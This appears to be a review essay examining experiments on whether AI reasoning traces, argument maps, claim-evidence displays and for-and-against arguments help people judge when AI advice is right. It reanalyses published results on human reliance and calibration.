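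Raw traces are also hard to follow. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), groups of 25 people rated different kinds of reasoning on a five-point scale. Traces from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, averaged 3.46 for whether readers could follow each step without confusion, compared with 4.84 for correct steps generated by an algorithm. *ReTrace* (2025) found that interactive diagrams of a trace took less mental effort than the raw text. Clearer reasoning should be easier to check, but it may also be more convincing when it is wrong.

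### Acting on what they notice

When people notice a flaw in the reasoning, they seem to take it into account. In Park and colleagues' experiment, participants who saw flawed reasoning and reported an error rated their agreement with the verdict at 3.30 on average, compared with 4.08 for those who missed the flaw. Trust averaged 1.99 among those who reported an error and 3.12 among those who missed it. People who missed the flaw were about as trusting as those who had seen sound reasoning.

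But people's existing moral views may instead have affected how they judged the AI's argument. Someone who already disagreed with a verdict had a reason to look for faults in the argument, while someone who agreed may have read it less critically, as confirmation bias would predict. The researchers did not ask people for their own view before showing them the AI's, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

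People can also act on a feature of the display that is unrelated to whether the answer is right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged the prices of used cars with an AI that combined two assessments, one based on photographs and the other on the car's specifications. Showing people both assessments made them follow the AI more when the assessments agreed, but made no difference when the assessments disagreed. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed.

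Participants could not have known that agreement between the AI's assessments was uninformative here. Two sources that agree are usually more reliable than two that conflict, so it was reasonable for participants to trust the AI more when its assessments agreed. To be consistent, they should also have trusted it less when the assessments conflicted, but they did not.

Explanations may affect reliance in several ways at once. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026), 200 people classified prices with an AI, and only some of them received explanations. Explanations made the AI seem more transparent. People who found it more transparent were less likely to give up a right answer for its wrong one, with their other attitudes held constant. But they also trusted its competence more and felt it bore more responsibility for the decision, and both attitudes were associated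 with adopting more wrong answers.

This could explain why the average effect of explanations is so small. The evidence is indirect, though, because the researchers randomly assigned the explanations but not participants' feelings about the AI. Participants who were inclined to follow the AI anyway may also have been inclined to describe it as competent and responsible.

### Reasoning traces on hard science problems

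Palod and colleagues tested reasoning traces on problems that most participants could not solve. They gave high school graduates eight questions each in mathematics, physics or chemistry, from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. DeepSeek R1 had answered four of the eight correctly. Participants judged whether each answer was right, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

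- **Answer only:** the question and the AI's answer.
- **Reasoning trace:** the full text that DeepSeek R1 had produced before answering.
- **Summary:** a shorter version of the trace, which another model had written.
- **One-sided explanation:** a post-hoc argument that the answer was right.
- **For-and-against explanation:** post-hoc arguments that it was right and that it was wrong.

| Condition | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination | Judgements correct |
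|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 60.4% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 56.2% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 58.3% |
| For-and-against explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 60.4% |

(The acceptance rates imply slightly different accuracies in some rows, such as 57.5% for the summary.)

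Palod and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that only the for-and-against explanation improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones and that the others merely persuaded them. People shown the reasoning trace and people shown the for-and-against explanation both judged 60.4% of answers correctly. When half the answers are wrong, the share of correct judgements equals 50% plus half the discrimination (the acceptance rate for right answers minus the acceptance rate for wrong ones), so groups with the same accuracy must have the same discrimination.

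The paper also describes the for-and-against group as the only one that accepted more right answers and fewer wrong answers than the answer-only group. But the table shows that the summary and reasoning-trace groups did too, although the reasoning-trace group's acceptance of wrong answers was only 0.2 points lower.

Of the two best displays, the trace made people more willing to accept answers whether they were right or wrong. People with the trace accepted about 7 percentage points more of both the right and the wrong answers than people with the for-and-against explanation. The better choice therefore depends on how often the AI is right and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If the AI were right 80% of the time and people accepted answers at the same rates as in the study, those with the trace would judge 69% of answers correctly and those with the for-and-against explanation 65%.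 Someone who accepted every answer would judge 80% correctly. The for-and-against explanation would be the better choice if accepting a wrong answer did much more harm than rejecting a right one.

The study's main measure is "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was lower with every kind of explanation, at between 40.9% and 43.9% in those four groups, compared with 47.3% for people who saw only the answer. Palod and colleagues nevertheless say that reasoning traces and post-hoc explanations increased false trust. They attribute the high figure in the answer-only group to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects. That is a reason to expect people to do badly without an explanation, but it doesn't support the claim that explanations increased false trust.

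None of these differences is firmly established. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgements, so its standard error is about 5 points. A gain in discrimination combines four of these rates, so its standard error is about 10 points, and the largest gain over the answer-only group was 15 points. These results are compatible with reasoning traces having either a useful effect or no effect.

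The results for people who said they could not solve a problem bear most directly on the third premise. Their judgements were right 58.9% of the time with the trace, 57.0% with the summary, 56.7% with arguments for and against, 51.2% with the one-sided explanation and 46.7% with only the answer. They may have been able to recognise some bad reasoning even though they could not work out the solution themselves. But people who see only an answer they can't check should be right about half the time, so part of the gap is probably due to bad luck in the answer-only group.

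Participants also rated whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the explanation helpful and 35.6% when they didn't. Yet the published percentages imply that the AI was right in about 55% of the first group of cases and 44% of the second. Participants relied heavily on an impression that was only weakly related to whether the AI was right, which suggests that the fourth premise held much better than the third.

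Participants rated the post-hoc argument for the answer most favourably, calling it helpful in 83.0% of responses, compared with 56.5% for the trace. The model that wrote this argument had played no part in producing the answer. People's sense of understanding an AI is therefore a poor guide to whether they have learned how it works.

### Radiologists and step-by-step explanations

The strongest result in favour of showing reasoning comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. A control group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4 output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for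 each, or a step-by-step explanation leading to one diagnosis.

Radiologists who saw step-by-step explanations were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). They were 7.2 points more accurate than the group that saw a plain diagnosis and 9.7 points more accurate than the group that saw ranked lists. Neither of those groups was clearly more accurate than the control group.

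| Format | AI's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Right diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list | 65% for the first diagnosis | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step by step | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation given with the diagnosis was correct. For the ranked list, "followed" means the radiologist gave the first diagnosis on the list.

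The ranked list seems to have done the most harm when the AI was wrong, although doctors often use such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look like a complete set, so physicians stop thinking of others. In three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was further down the list.

Spitzer and colleagues attribute the success of the step-by-step format to radiologists' ability to check the reasoning. If so, radiologists who saw the steps should have rejected more wrong diagnoses than those who saw only a diagnosis, but the two groups followed wrong diagnoses about equally often. The step-by-step group also followed correct diagnoses slightly more often when the explanation contained errors (94.0%) than when it was correct (90.8%). They may have checked the diagnosis against the image and their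 own knowledge, and paid less attention to the steps.

A simpler explanation for part of the gain is that the AI was right more often. When asked to reason step by step, GPT-4 changed its diagnoses as well as the text around them, and produced one more right answer in 20 than in the plain format. Since radiologists followed right diagnoses about nine times in ten, one extra right answer could raise their average score by up to 4.5 points, more than half of the 7.2-point advantage over a plain diagnosis.

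Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this difference in two ways. In a regression that adjusted for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct, radiologists still did better with the step-by-step format. When the analysis included only cases where the AI's output was either correct in every format or incorrect in every format, the format made no significant difference. On those cases, radiologists scored 77.6% without AI, 89.6% with a plain diagnosis, 94.0% with step-by-step explanations and 95.8% with ranked lists.

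The first method keeps all 20 cases, but a case that GPT-4 gets wrong in one format and right in another may also be harder or easier for people. With so few cases, a regression can't fully separate the effect of GPT-4's correctness from that of the case's difficulty. The second method, as Spitzer and colleagues point out, discards the cases where the formats differed most. The high scores suggest that the AI was right in most of the remaining cases, so they can't show much about how well radiologists resist wrong advice.

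The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for asking an AI to reason step by step than for showing radiologists the steps. It also gives little reason to make radiologists more sceptical of AI advice in general, because GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the four groups.

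## Argument maps, claim-and-evidence displays and editable reasoning

Readers of a long reasoning trace must work out which sentences are claims, which support those claims, and which the answer depends on. Structured displays do some of this sorting for them. An argument map puts each claim in a box and draws lines to the reasons for and against it. A claim-and-evidence display links each statement in an AI's answer to the passage that supports it. An editable display lets users change a step in the reasoning and have the AI answer again.

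Researchers in Microsoft's *Tools for Thought* programme, which studies how AI could help people think better, write that "AI should challenge, not obey" and recommend argument mapping as one way of "exposing flawed reasoning". In *Glassbox*, Nowak, Bickov and colleagues (2026) present a chat system that draws a map beside each answer. They argue that the map saves readers from having to reconstruct the argument from ordinary text before they can check it. Proponents also hope that maps will expose missing steps and let users correct one step without throwing out the rest.

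### The same advice as prose and as a map

Suppose someone asks an AI whether to change jobs, and it answers:

> Take the job nearer home. You would walk to work instead of driving, which saves an hour a day. It pays 3,000 less a year, but you could sell your car, which costs 3,500 a year to run.

As a map, the advice looks like this:

- Claim: Take the job nearer home.
  - Reason: You would save an hour a day by walking to work.
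  - Objection: The job pays 3,000 less a year.
    - Reply: Selling the car would save 3,500 a year.
      - Unstated assumption: You don't need the car for anything else.

The map shows that the reply to the objection depends on an assumption left unstated in the prose. Someone who drives their children to school can reject that assumption and still accept that the job would save time. But the map can't show whether the car costs 3,500 a year, or how much pay an hour a day is worth. If the AI left out that the new employer is about to go bankrupt, the map will leave it out too.

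An argument map shows an unstated assumption only if whoever drew the map added it. In most of these systems an AI draws the map, and it may leave out the same steps the prose left out. Nowak and colleagues also note that a map shows the model's stated reasoning rather than its internal computation, so diagramming an unfaithful explanation doesn't make it faithful.

### Maps and matrices before AI

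Teachers used argument maps long before chatbots. In *Cultivating Expertise in Informal Reasoning* (2004), van Gelder, Bissett and Cumming reported that students made large gains in critical thinking over a one-semester course built around mapping software. However, the students also practised on arguments throughout the course, which might have helped them without the maps. Nowak and colleagues cite later research, including a 2026 meta-analysis, as evidence that maps improve comprehension and critical thinking.

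The benefits students get from drawing argument maps may not carry over to reading an AI's maps, because readers don't have to decide for themselves what supports what. In *Guided Sensemaking*, Bhatia, Parent and colleagues (2026) propose a system that leaves more of this work to users, who write their own arguments. AI agents then map the arguments and ask about gaps. The researchers have not yet tested whether this improves reasoning.

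A classroom study of an AI writing tool, *Lessons from Real-World Deployment of a Cognition-Preserving Writing Tool* (2026), found that students who made more use of one of the tool's interactive features wrote better arguments, while those who more often had the AI regenerate a draft wrote worse ones. These correlations don't show that either habit changed the quality of the writing, because stronger writers may have used the tool differently.

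Intelligence agencies have a structured method aimed at confirmation bias, called analysis of competing hypotheses, which the CIA analyst Richards Heuer developed. Analysts list the possible explanations across the top of a matrix and the evidence down the side. They mark whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation, and favour the explanation with the least evidence against it. This should stop them from collecting support for a favourite explanation while ignoring that the same evidence fits its rivals.

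Tests of the method have been disappointing. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Lehner, Adelman and colleagues, 2008) found that it reduced the bias only among people without professional experience of analysis. In a 2019 experiment, Whitesmith found no significant reduction. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or not. Those who used it skipped some of the steps, and the evidence on confirmation bias was mixed. The method may also have made judgements less consistent and less accurate.

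The matrix can also discard useful information. Suppose a symptom occurs in 90% of patients with one illness and 30% of patients with another. The symptom is consistent with both, so it appears uninformative in a simple matrix, even though it favours the first illness by 3 to 1.

### Maps against text with the same content

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Graphionale*, compared AI reasoning in an argument map with the same reasoning in text with headings and bullet points. They assigned 204 people to one of the two formats and to either verbal or visual puzzles. People solved verbal puzzles such as working out when someone could have gone to the park from a list of their movements, or visual puzzles in which they completed a pattern of shapes. Participants answered each of 15 puzzles alone, saw the AI's reasoning, and answered again. The AI's reasoning led to a wrong answer on five of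 the puzzles.

| Change with a map instead of text | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | −14.4 points | +11.2 points |
| Right answers accepted | −2.6 points | −18.6 points |
| Discrimination | +11.8 points | −29.8 points |
| Wrong answers replaced with right ones | +12.7 points | −23.3 points |

(The −2.6 and +11.2, and the discrimination figures that depend on them, follow from the estimates in Wang and colleagues' statistical model. Neither the −2.6 nor the +11.2 is clearly different from zero.)

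On verbal puzzles, the map seems to have helped people recognise wrong reasoning rather than just making them more sceptical. With it, they accepted far fewer of the AI's wrong answers and only slightly fewer of its right ones, and they more often found the right answer after rejecting a wrong one. The benefit came from the hard puzzles, where acceptance of wrong answers fell by 19.9 points. But because the AI was right on two thirds of the puzzles, the map improved people's decisions to accept or reject its answers by only about 3 points overall.

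On visual puzzles, the map made people much worse at telling right reasoning from wrong. Wang and colleagues think this is because the map translated shapes into abstract statements, which people then had to compare with the picture. Participants also spent less time on these puzzles with the map (28.2 seconds on average) than with text (36.7 seconds).

The kinds of mistakes in the AI's reasoning may also have mattered. In the wrong answers Wang and colleagues examined, invalid conclusions from sound evidence were most common in verbal puzzles, and invented or incorrect evidence was especially common in visual ones. A map shows which statements support a conclusion, so it could help people spot a bad inference, but it can't show whether a shape in the picture is a square. This can't be the whole explanation, because people with maps also rejected more right answers on visual puzzles.

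The effect also depended on need for cognition (enjoyment of effortful thinking). On verbal puzzles, the map reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 19.5 points among people who scored high, but made no reliable difference among those who scored low. But across both kinds of puzzle, people with a higher need for cognition were also more likely to reject right answers when they had a map than when they didn't.

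### Finding the faulty step

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, 2025) report the largest gain from a graph. They asked 125 university students to judge AI solutions to school maths problems and to name the faulty step in any they thought wrong. Each student saw ten solutions in one of four formats.

| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step named correctly |
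|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Interactive pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% |

Nine of the ten solutions were wrong, so a student who called every solution wrong without reading it would have scored 90%, more than the average with any format. Higher scores in the first column could therefore reflect either better judgement or more suspicion. The second column is stronger evidence of better judgement, because suspicion alone isn't enough to identify the faulty step.

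The graph's own contribution is less clear. All three interactive formats also summarised the problem, gave each variable its own colour and had controls for moving through the solution. Interactive text had these features but no graph, and its gain over plain text was more than half the graph's on both measures. The differences between the three interactive formats were not statistically significant.

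*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six ways of writing out an AI's reasoning. Each of the 50 participants worked on three problems from one area (arithmetic, logic or factual questions) and saw all six formats for each problem. One problem tested whether they understood the structure of the reasoning, one tested whether they could find errors, and one measured how much they trusted the reasoning.

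| Format | Preferred overall | Found the planted error | Saw an error in sound reasoning | Would rely on it (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% | 3.32 |
| Plain step-by-step text | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% | 4.04 |
| Several attempts and a vote | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% | 3.37 |
| A plan, then the solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% | 3.88 |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% | 3.52 |
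| A reusable template | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% | 3.54 |

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer more structured formats but check simpler ones better. Only two more people preferred a plan than preferred plain text (13 against 11). In the error test, each participant judged each format only once, so every format had at most 50 judgements, divided between faulty and sound reasoning. The false-alarm rates of 7.7% and 19.2% would correspond to two and five mistakes in 26 judgements, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

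The gap in finding errors between plain text and a plan is too large to dismiss easily. But structure in general can't explain it, because people found 90.5% of errors when the AI split the question into smaller problems. A plan may give readers two places to look for a mistake, while smaller problems may give them separate answers to check. The comparison with smaller problems is imperfect, because on factual questions the researchers planted errors only in the smaller-problems format and the template.

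More structure didn't clearly improve understanding either. When asked whether the reasoning changed direction, 60% of participants identified a change in the version with a plan and 58% in plain text. They also disagreed about which step did most to produce the answer. Agreement (where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement) was 0.30 with plain text, 0.26 with a plan and 0.19 with smaller problems. Agreement this low means that many participants must have missed the right step, if there was one, though even high agreement wouldn't show that they had picked it.

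The trust ratings show which formats people were willing to rely on, but not whether their trust was well placed, because participants rated only reasoning that led to right answers.

### Linking claims to evidence

Argument maps don't show whether a premise is true. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested a display that addresses this weakness by breaking an AI's answer into separate claims and matching them with claims and evidence in scientific papers. Users can see which of the AI's claims have no match and which relevant claims from the papers the AI left out.

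The display relies on an AI to find the claims. On biomedical abstracts, its extraction method recovered 88% of the claims that human annotators had marked. On another set of papers, it recovered 62% of the claims that an AI had listed.

Twenty-six NASA researchers each edited two AI-written texts about Mars missions, one with PaperTrail and one with ordinary links to source passages. Average trust in the AI was 3.68 out of 7 with PaperTrail and 4.22 with ordinary links. Their reliance on the AI's text was about the same, at 0.75 and 0.73. Martin-Boyle and colleagues calculated reliance as:

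reliance = 1 − (words added, deleted or replaced ÷ number of words in the longer version)

The count ignored common words such as "the". A score of 1 means that someone left the text unchanged, and lower scores mean more rewriting.

This measure doesn't show whether people accepted mistakes. Someone who checks every claim and finds them all correct may change nothing, while someone who rewrites good sentences to suit their style gets a low score. The researchers could have measured overreliance by planting false claims in the texts and counting how many survived.

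Time pressure may also explain the lack of change. Participants had about 20 minutes per text, more than half mentioned the pressure, and some complained that the system was slow. They may have become more doubtful but lacked the time to act on their doubts. With ordinary links, people who trusted the AI more also edited its text less (a correlation of 0.57), but with PaperTrail the correlation was only 0.06. The study had 26 participants, so it could also have missed a modest change in how much they edited.

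### Changing the AI's reasoning

In *Interactive Reasoning*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2025) built Hippo, a system that turns an AI's reasoning trace into a tree of topics. Users can add, delete or rewrite parts of the tree before the AI gives its final answer, and Hippo sometimes pauses to ask them for missing details. Sixteen people used both Hippo and an ordinary editable text trace to work on personal dilemmas, such as whether to step in when ageing parents can no longer manage their money but don't want help.

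On seven-point scales, participants' average rating of their control over the reasoning rose from 4.19 with text to 5.75 with Hippo. Ratings of their awareness of the AI's assumptions rose from 4.69 to 6.25, and of their confidence in the decision from 5.06 to 6.06. But the dilemmas had no correct answers, so the study can't show whether people had good reason to feel more confident. Participants also rarely changed the tree unless Hippo prompted them for input, which suggests that people won't necessarily look for steps to correct just because they can edit them.

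Editing can also make the AI's answer fit what the user already believes. In an example from Nowak and colleagues, a researcher asks whether to accept another request to review a paper. Glassbox first scores the case for accepting at 40%. The researcher raises the AI's confidence that they have enough time from 0.60 to 0.90, which lifts the score to 52%. The AI then adopts the change, drops an objection that the researcher has answered in a note, and produces a new map with a score of 63%.

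The researcher presumably knows their schedule better than the AI does, so this may be a useful correction. But someone who wants to say yes and overestimates their free time could make the same changes. The higher score would then look like support from the AI for a belief the user had supplied.

The arithmetic behind such scores can mislead people too. An earlier kind of system that Nowak and colleagues describe uses a rule called DF-QuAD. With a starting score *b*, combined support *s* and combined opposition *o*, the score for a claim is:

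- *b* + (1 − *b*) × (*s* − *o*), if support is at least as strong as opposition
- *b* − *b* × (*o* − *s*), if opposition is stronger

In the job example, suppose the starting score is 0.5, the saved time has a strength of 0.6 and the lower pay has a strength of 0.8. The score for taking the job is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40. The rule combines two reasons on the same side as 1 − (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂), which counts each as separate support. If the AI lists "you would save an hour a day" and "you would have more free time" as two reasons of strength 0.6, their combined strength is 0.84 and the score rises to 0.52, so counting one reason twice changes the advice from no to yes.

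A finished map also doesn't show how much thinking the user did. *GroundWork* (2026) studied experts using another system and found that similar argument structures could come from very different reasoning and different divisions of work between the person and the AI. A user who tested every link might end up with much the same map as one who accepted what the AI proposed.

### Liking, understanding and deciding

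People can like a display that doesn't improve their understanding of the argument, and better understanding doesn't always lead to a better decision. For example, someone could follow every step of the advice about the job and still not know what their car costs to run. Studies often measure only one or two of liking, understanding and decision quality.

In *ReTrace*, 17 of 18 participants preferred interactive diagrams of an AI's reasoning trace to the raw text. They also wrote somewhat better summaries of the AI's strategy with the diagrams. Their understanding improved most clearly when they estimated how much of the trace the AI had spent checking its work. The typical error fell from 14.6 percentage points to 0.3, but the diagrams displayed that figure. When participants judged whether the AI's answer was right, 17 of 18 were correct with raw text, 17 with one diagram and 16 with the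 other. The questions were easy, so there was almost no room for improvement.

In Wang and colleagues' experiment with argument maps, liking and performance went in opposite directions:

| Effect of the map, compared with text | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (7-point scale) | −0.76 | +0.74 |
| Mental effort (7-point scale) | +0.53 | +0.94 |
| Telling right reasoning from wrong | Better | Worse |

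For both kinds of puzzle, these users found the less effective format more satisfying, so their satisfaction would be a poor basis for choosing between maps and text. But a display that users rate lower isn't necessarily more effective. PaperTrail scored lower than ordinary links for usability, 4.48 against 5.05, and had no measurable effect on how much people edited.

Conklin and North (2026), in *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought*, plan a study comparing ordinary chat, chat with raw reasoning, and a workspace where people can inspect and revise the reasoning, using both right and wrong advice. They intend to measure how well people understand the reasoning separately from how often they accept wrong advice and reject right advice.

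## Giving arguments for and against the AI's answer

Reasoning traces and argument maps usually start from the AI's own answer, so a user can check every step and never consider a different answer. Another kind of aid also gives arguments against that answer. The AI may argue for each option in turn, or a second AI may play devil's advocate against whatever answer the first AI or a group of people prefers.

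### Consider the opposite

The idea predates chatbots. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) had people with strong views on the death penalty read studies of whether it deters murder. In a similar earlier experiment, people's views had become more extreme whichever way the evidence pointed. Lord and colleagues compared two instructions that might prevent this.

*How to overcome bias* (Stafford, 2017) describes two sets of instructions. In one, people were asked to be "as objective and unbiased as possible", like a judge or juror weighing all the evidence. In the other, they had to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. For example, a supporter of the death penalty who admired a study showing that it reduced murders would have to imagine the same methods showing that it didn't.

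People who got the fairness instruction were as biased as those in the earlier experiment. People who considered the opposite no longer rated the studies on their own side more highly, and their views did not become more extreme. Considering the opposite also worked better than the fairness instruction in a second experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality. Across the two experiments, Lord and colleagues used both instructions and materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable, and the materials are closer to what an AI display would do.

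Stafford suggests that people already wanted to be right but lacked a method. Someone who believes they are being fair sees nothing to change when asked to be fair. A wish to please the researchers can't easily explain the result, because the fairness instruction made it more obvious what the researchers wanted.

Ignoring a study's result when rating its methods can also be a mistake. If a careful-looking study finds that water boils at 50°C at sea level, the result is a reason to suspect the thermometer. Mixed evidence may also make people's views more extreme less often than the early experiments suggested. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* reports that people seldom move from a moderate view to a more extreme one after reading such evidence.

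Considering the opposite can also weaken anchoring. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found in 2000 that an anchor had less effect on experts who listed arguments against it. In a second study, the effects of the anchor and the arguments added together. This suggests that the arguments may offset the anchor's effect rather than remove it. If so, strong enough arguments could push people too far the other way.

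### When an opposing argument should change the user's answer

Users of AI advice usually read the case against the AI's answer instead of thinking of it themselves. This takes less effort and may raise a point they would have missed. But a language model can write a fluent case for almost any answer, so the mere existence of an opposing argument is little reason to doubt the AI's answer. The arguments help people choose only if the argument for the right answer tends to be more convincing.

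Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time on questions with two options. A user who knows nothing about the subject reads an argument for each option, and finds the argument for the correct option more convincing 65% of the time, whether or not the AI is right. Before the user reads the arguments, the odds that the AI is right are 3 to 1.

| More convincing argument | Odds that the AI is right | Chance that the AI is right |
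|---|---|---|
| For the AI's answer | 3 × 65/35 ≈ 5.6 to 1 | 85% |
| Against the AI's answer | 3 × 35/65 ≈ 1.6 to 1 | 62% |

The user should accept the AI's answer in both cases. Reading the arguments should change how confident they are and could help them decide which answers to check further, but a user who always went with the more convincing argument would be right only 65% of the time. To do better than accepting every answer, they would need to pick the right argument more than 75% of the time, or recognise the occasional argument that settles the question.

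People may find it difficult to pick out the right argument. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in an experiment with 369 people that persuasive presentation can sway the judges of AI debates regardless of which side is right.

*Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (Suh, Alperin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a devil's advocate that challenges the AI's explanation instead of only defending another answer. It might point out that two methods of explaining a decision identify different facts as the most important, or that changing one fact by 10% would reverse the decision. Such challenges could give users evidence of how fragile a particular answer is, which a fluent counterargument may not. Suh and colleagues have not tested the proposal.

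### Questioning an AI that is right three times in four

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether arguments for both answers help people supervise an AI that knows more than they do. In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. People first answered alone, with 55% accuracy, then questioned GPT-3.5 and answered again. Half read the model's arguments for both options before questioning it.

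The researchers told everyone that the AI was right most of the time, but not always. They had asked GPT-3.5 the questions directly beforehand, and they gave each person three that it got right and one that it got wrong.

| | Read both arguments | Did not read them |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers right | 73% | 69% |
| Right if they had always accepted the AI's answer | 75% | 75% |
| Average shift toward the AI's answer (log-odds) | 1.07 | 1.60 |
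| The same shift as a multiple of the odds | 2.9 | 5.0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.376 | 0.329 |

People who did not read the arguments did clearly worse than they would have by accepting every answer the AI gave. People who read them did about as well as they would have by accepting every answer, but the 4-point difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

Recchia and colleagues report that people who read the arguments were more accurate on the questions the AI had got wrong, with no matching loss on the questions it had got right. If the arguments did not raise accuracy where the AI was right, a 4-point gain overall implies a gain of about 16 points or more on the quarter of questions where it was wrong. The researchers had not originally planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

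Across both groups, people answered those questions correctly in 72 of 192 cases, but not always by resisting wrong advice. In 20 of the 72, GPT-3.5 supported the right answer during the conversation, although it had given the wrong one beforehand. In another 40, people got the model to contradict itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways. Catching contradictions will help less with an AI that is consistently wrong.

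The arguments also brought people's average trust in the AI closer to the level its accuracy justified. Advice that is right 75% of the time should multiply the odds on the recommended answer by 3, if the adviser's errors are unrelated to the user's. People who read the arguments multiplied the odds by 2.9 on average. Those who did not multiplied them by 5.0, which would be appropriate for an AI that was right 83% of the time.

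Yet the group that read the arguments had a worse Brier score than the other group. The Brier score measures how far people's stated probabilities were from the truth. An average shift can be about right even if people move too far on some questions and not far enough on others. Recchia and colleagues think the other group scored better because it was more confident in an AI that was usually right.

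The study gives only weak evidence that the arguments helped people tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Overall, people moved further toward the AI's answer when it was right (1.51 in log-odds) than when it was wrong (0.80), but the researchers found no clear sign that reading both arguments widened this gap.

### False balance

Equal space for both sides can make a likely answer and an unlikely one look evenly matched. If an AI is right 95% of the time, and each option gets a paragraph of similar length and polish, users may start rejecting good advice. Whether the display improves accuracy overall depends on how often the AI is right:

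gain when the AI is wrong × share of wrong answers > loss when the AI is right × share of right answers

Suppose two-sided arguments raise accuracy by 16 points on questions the AI gets wrong. If the AI is right 75% of the time, a loss of just over 5 points on the questions it gets right would cancel the gain. If it is right 95% of the time, a loss of less than 1 point would. A display that raises overall accuracy with a weak AI could therefore lower it with a better one, even if people respond to the arguments in the same way.

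Recchia and colleagues' first study partly supports this objection. People who read both arguments moved less toward the AI's answer and had worse Brier scores, but they did not clearly reject more right answers. Recchia and colleagues also describe an experiment by Kenton and colleagues in which weaker language models judged the answers of stronger ones. Giving the judges both sides made them more accurate when the stronger model was wrong and less accurate when it was right, with no consistent gain overall. People may respond differently from language models, or the study with people may have been too small to detect an increase in rejected right answers.

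Palod and colleagues' experiment with for-and-against explanations can't test this objection, because the AI was wrong half the time, so the two sides really were equally likely to be right.

Some research on AI debate has the same limitation. Recchia and colleagues cite experiments in which people judged more accurately after a debate between two AIs than after hearing from a single AI. But the experimenters had made the single AI argue for the wrong answer half the time, so always accepting its answer would give only 50% accuracy. In ordinary use, an AI argues for its own answer, which is often right. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with a debate or similar method than with a leading model's own answer and argument.

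Listing alternatives is different from arguing for them. In Spitzer and colleagues' study, radiologists who saw ranked lists of diagnoses usually followed the first diagnosis even when it was wrong, the opposite of what we would expect from false balance.

A designer could reduce false balance by showing, beside the arguments, how likely each answer is to be right. Recchia and colleagues told participants only that the AI was usually right, so participants had to guess how often. We can't tell from the study how people would have weighed the same arguments if they had known the AI was right 75% of the time.

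### Online research after seeing the AI's answer

In their second study, Recchia and colleagues let people look for evidence themselves. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, on much the same subjects as before. For each question, participants gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer and its argument, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half the participants also received a list of questions, generated by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer.

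The suggested questions did not help. People with them got 73% of answers right, compared with 74% for those without, and both groups could have scored 75% by accepting every answer without research. Among the first 67 participants, the group with suggestions did significantly worse (72% against 74%). That difference disappeared among the other 39, who could earn $15 for each right answer. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to lead non-experts in a useful direction.

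Participants became more confident in the AI's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias. They think participants expected the AI to be right and became surer whenever they found support for any of its claims, including claims that didn't settle the question.

However, the research helped people somewhat in telling right answers from wrong ones, because their confidence rose less when the AI was wrong than when it was right. The questions that GPT-4 got wrong may also be ones where websites are misleading or hard to understand, in which case even an unbiased researcher could become surer of the wrong answer. To separate these explanations, we would need to know how well people did on the same questions when they researched them without seeing the AI's answer.

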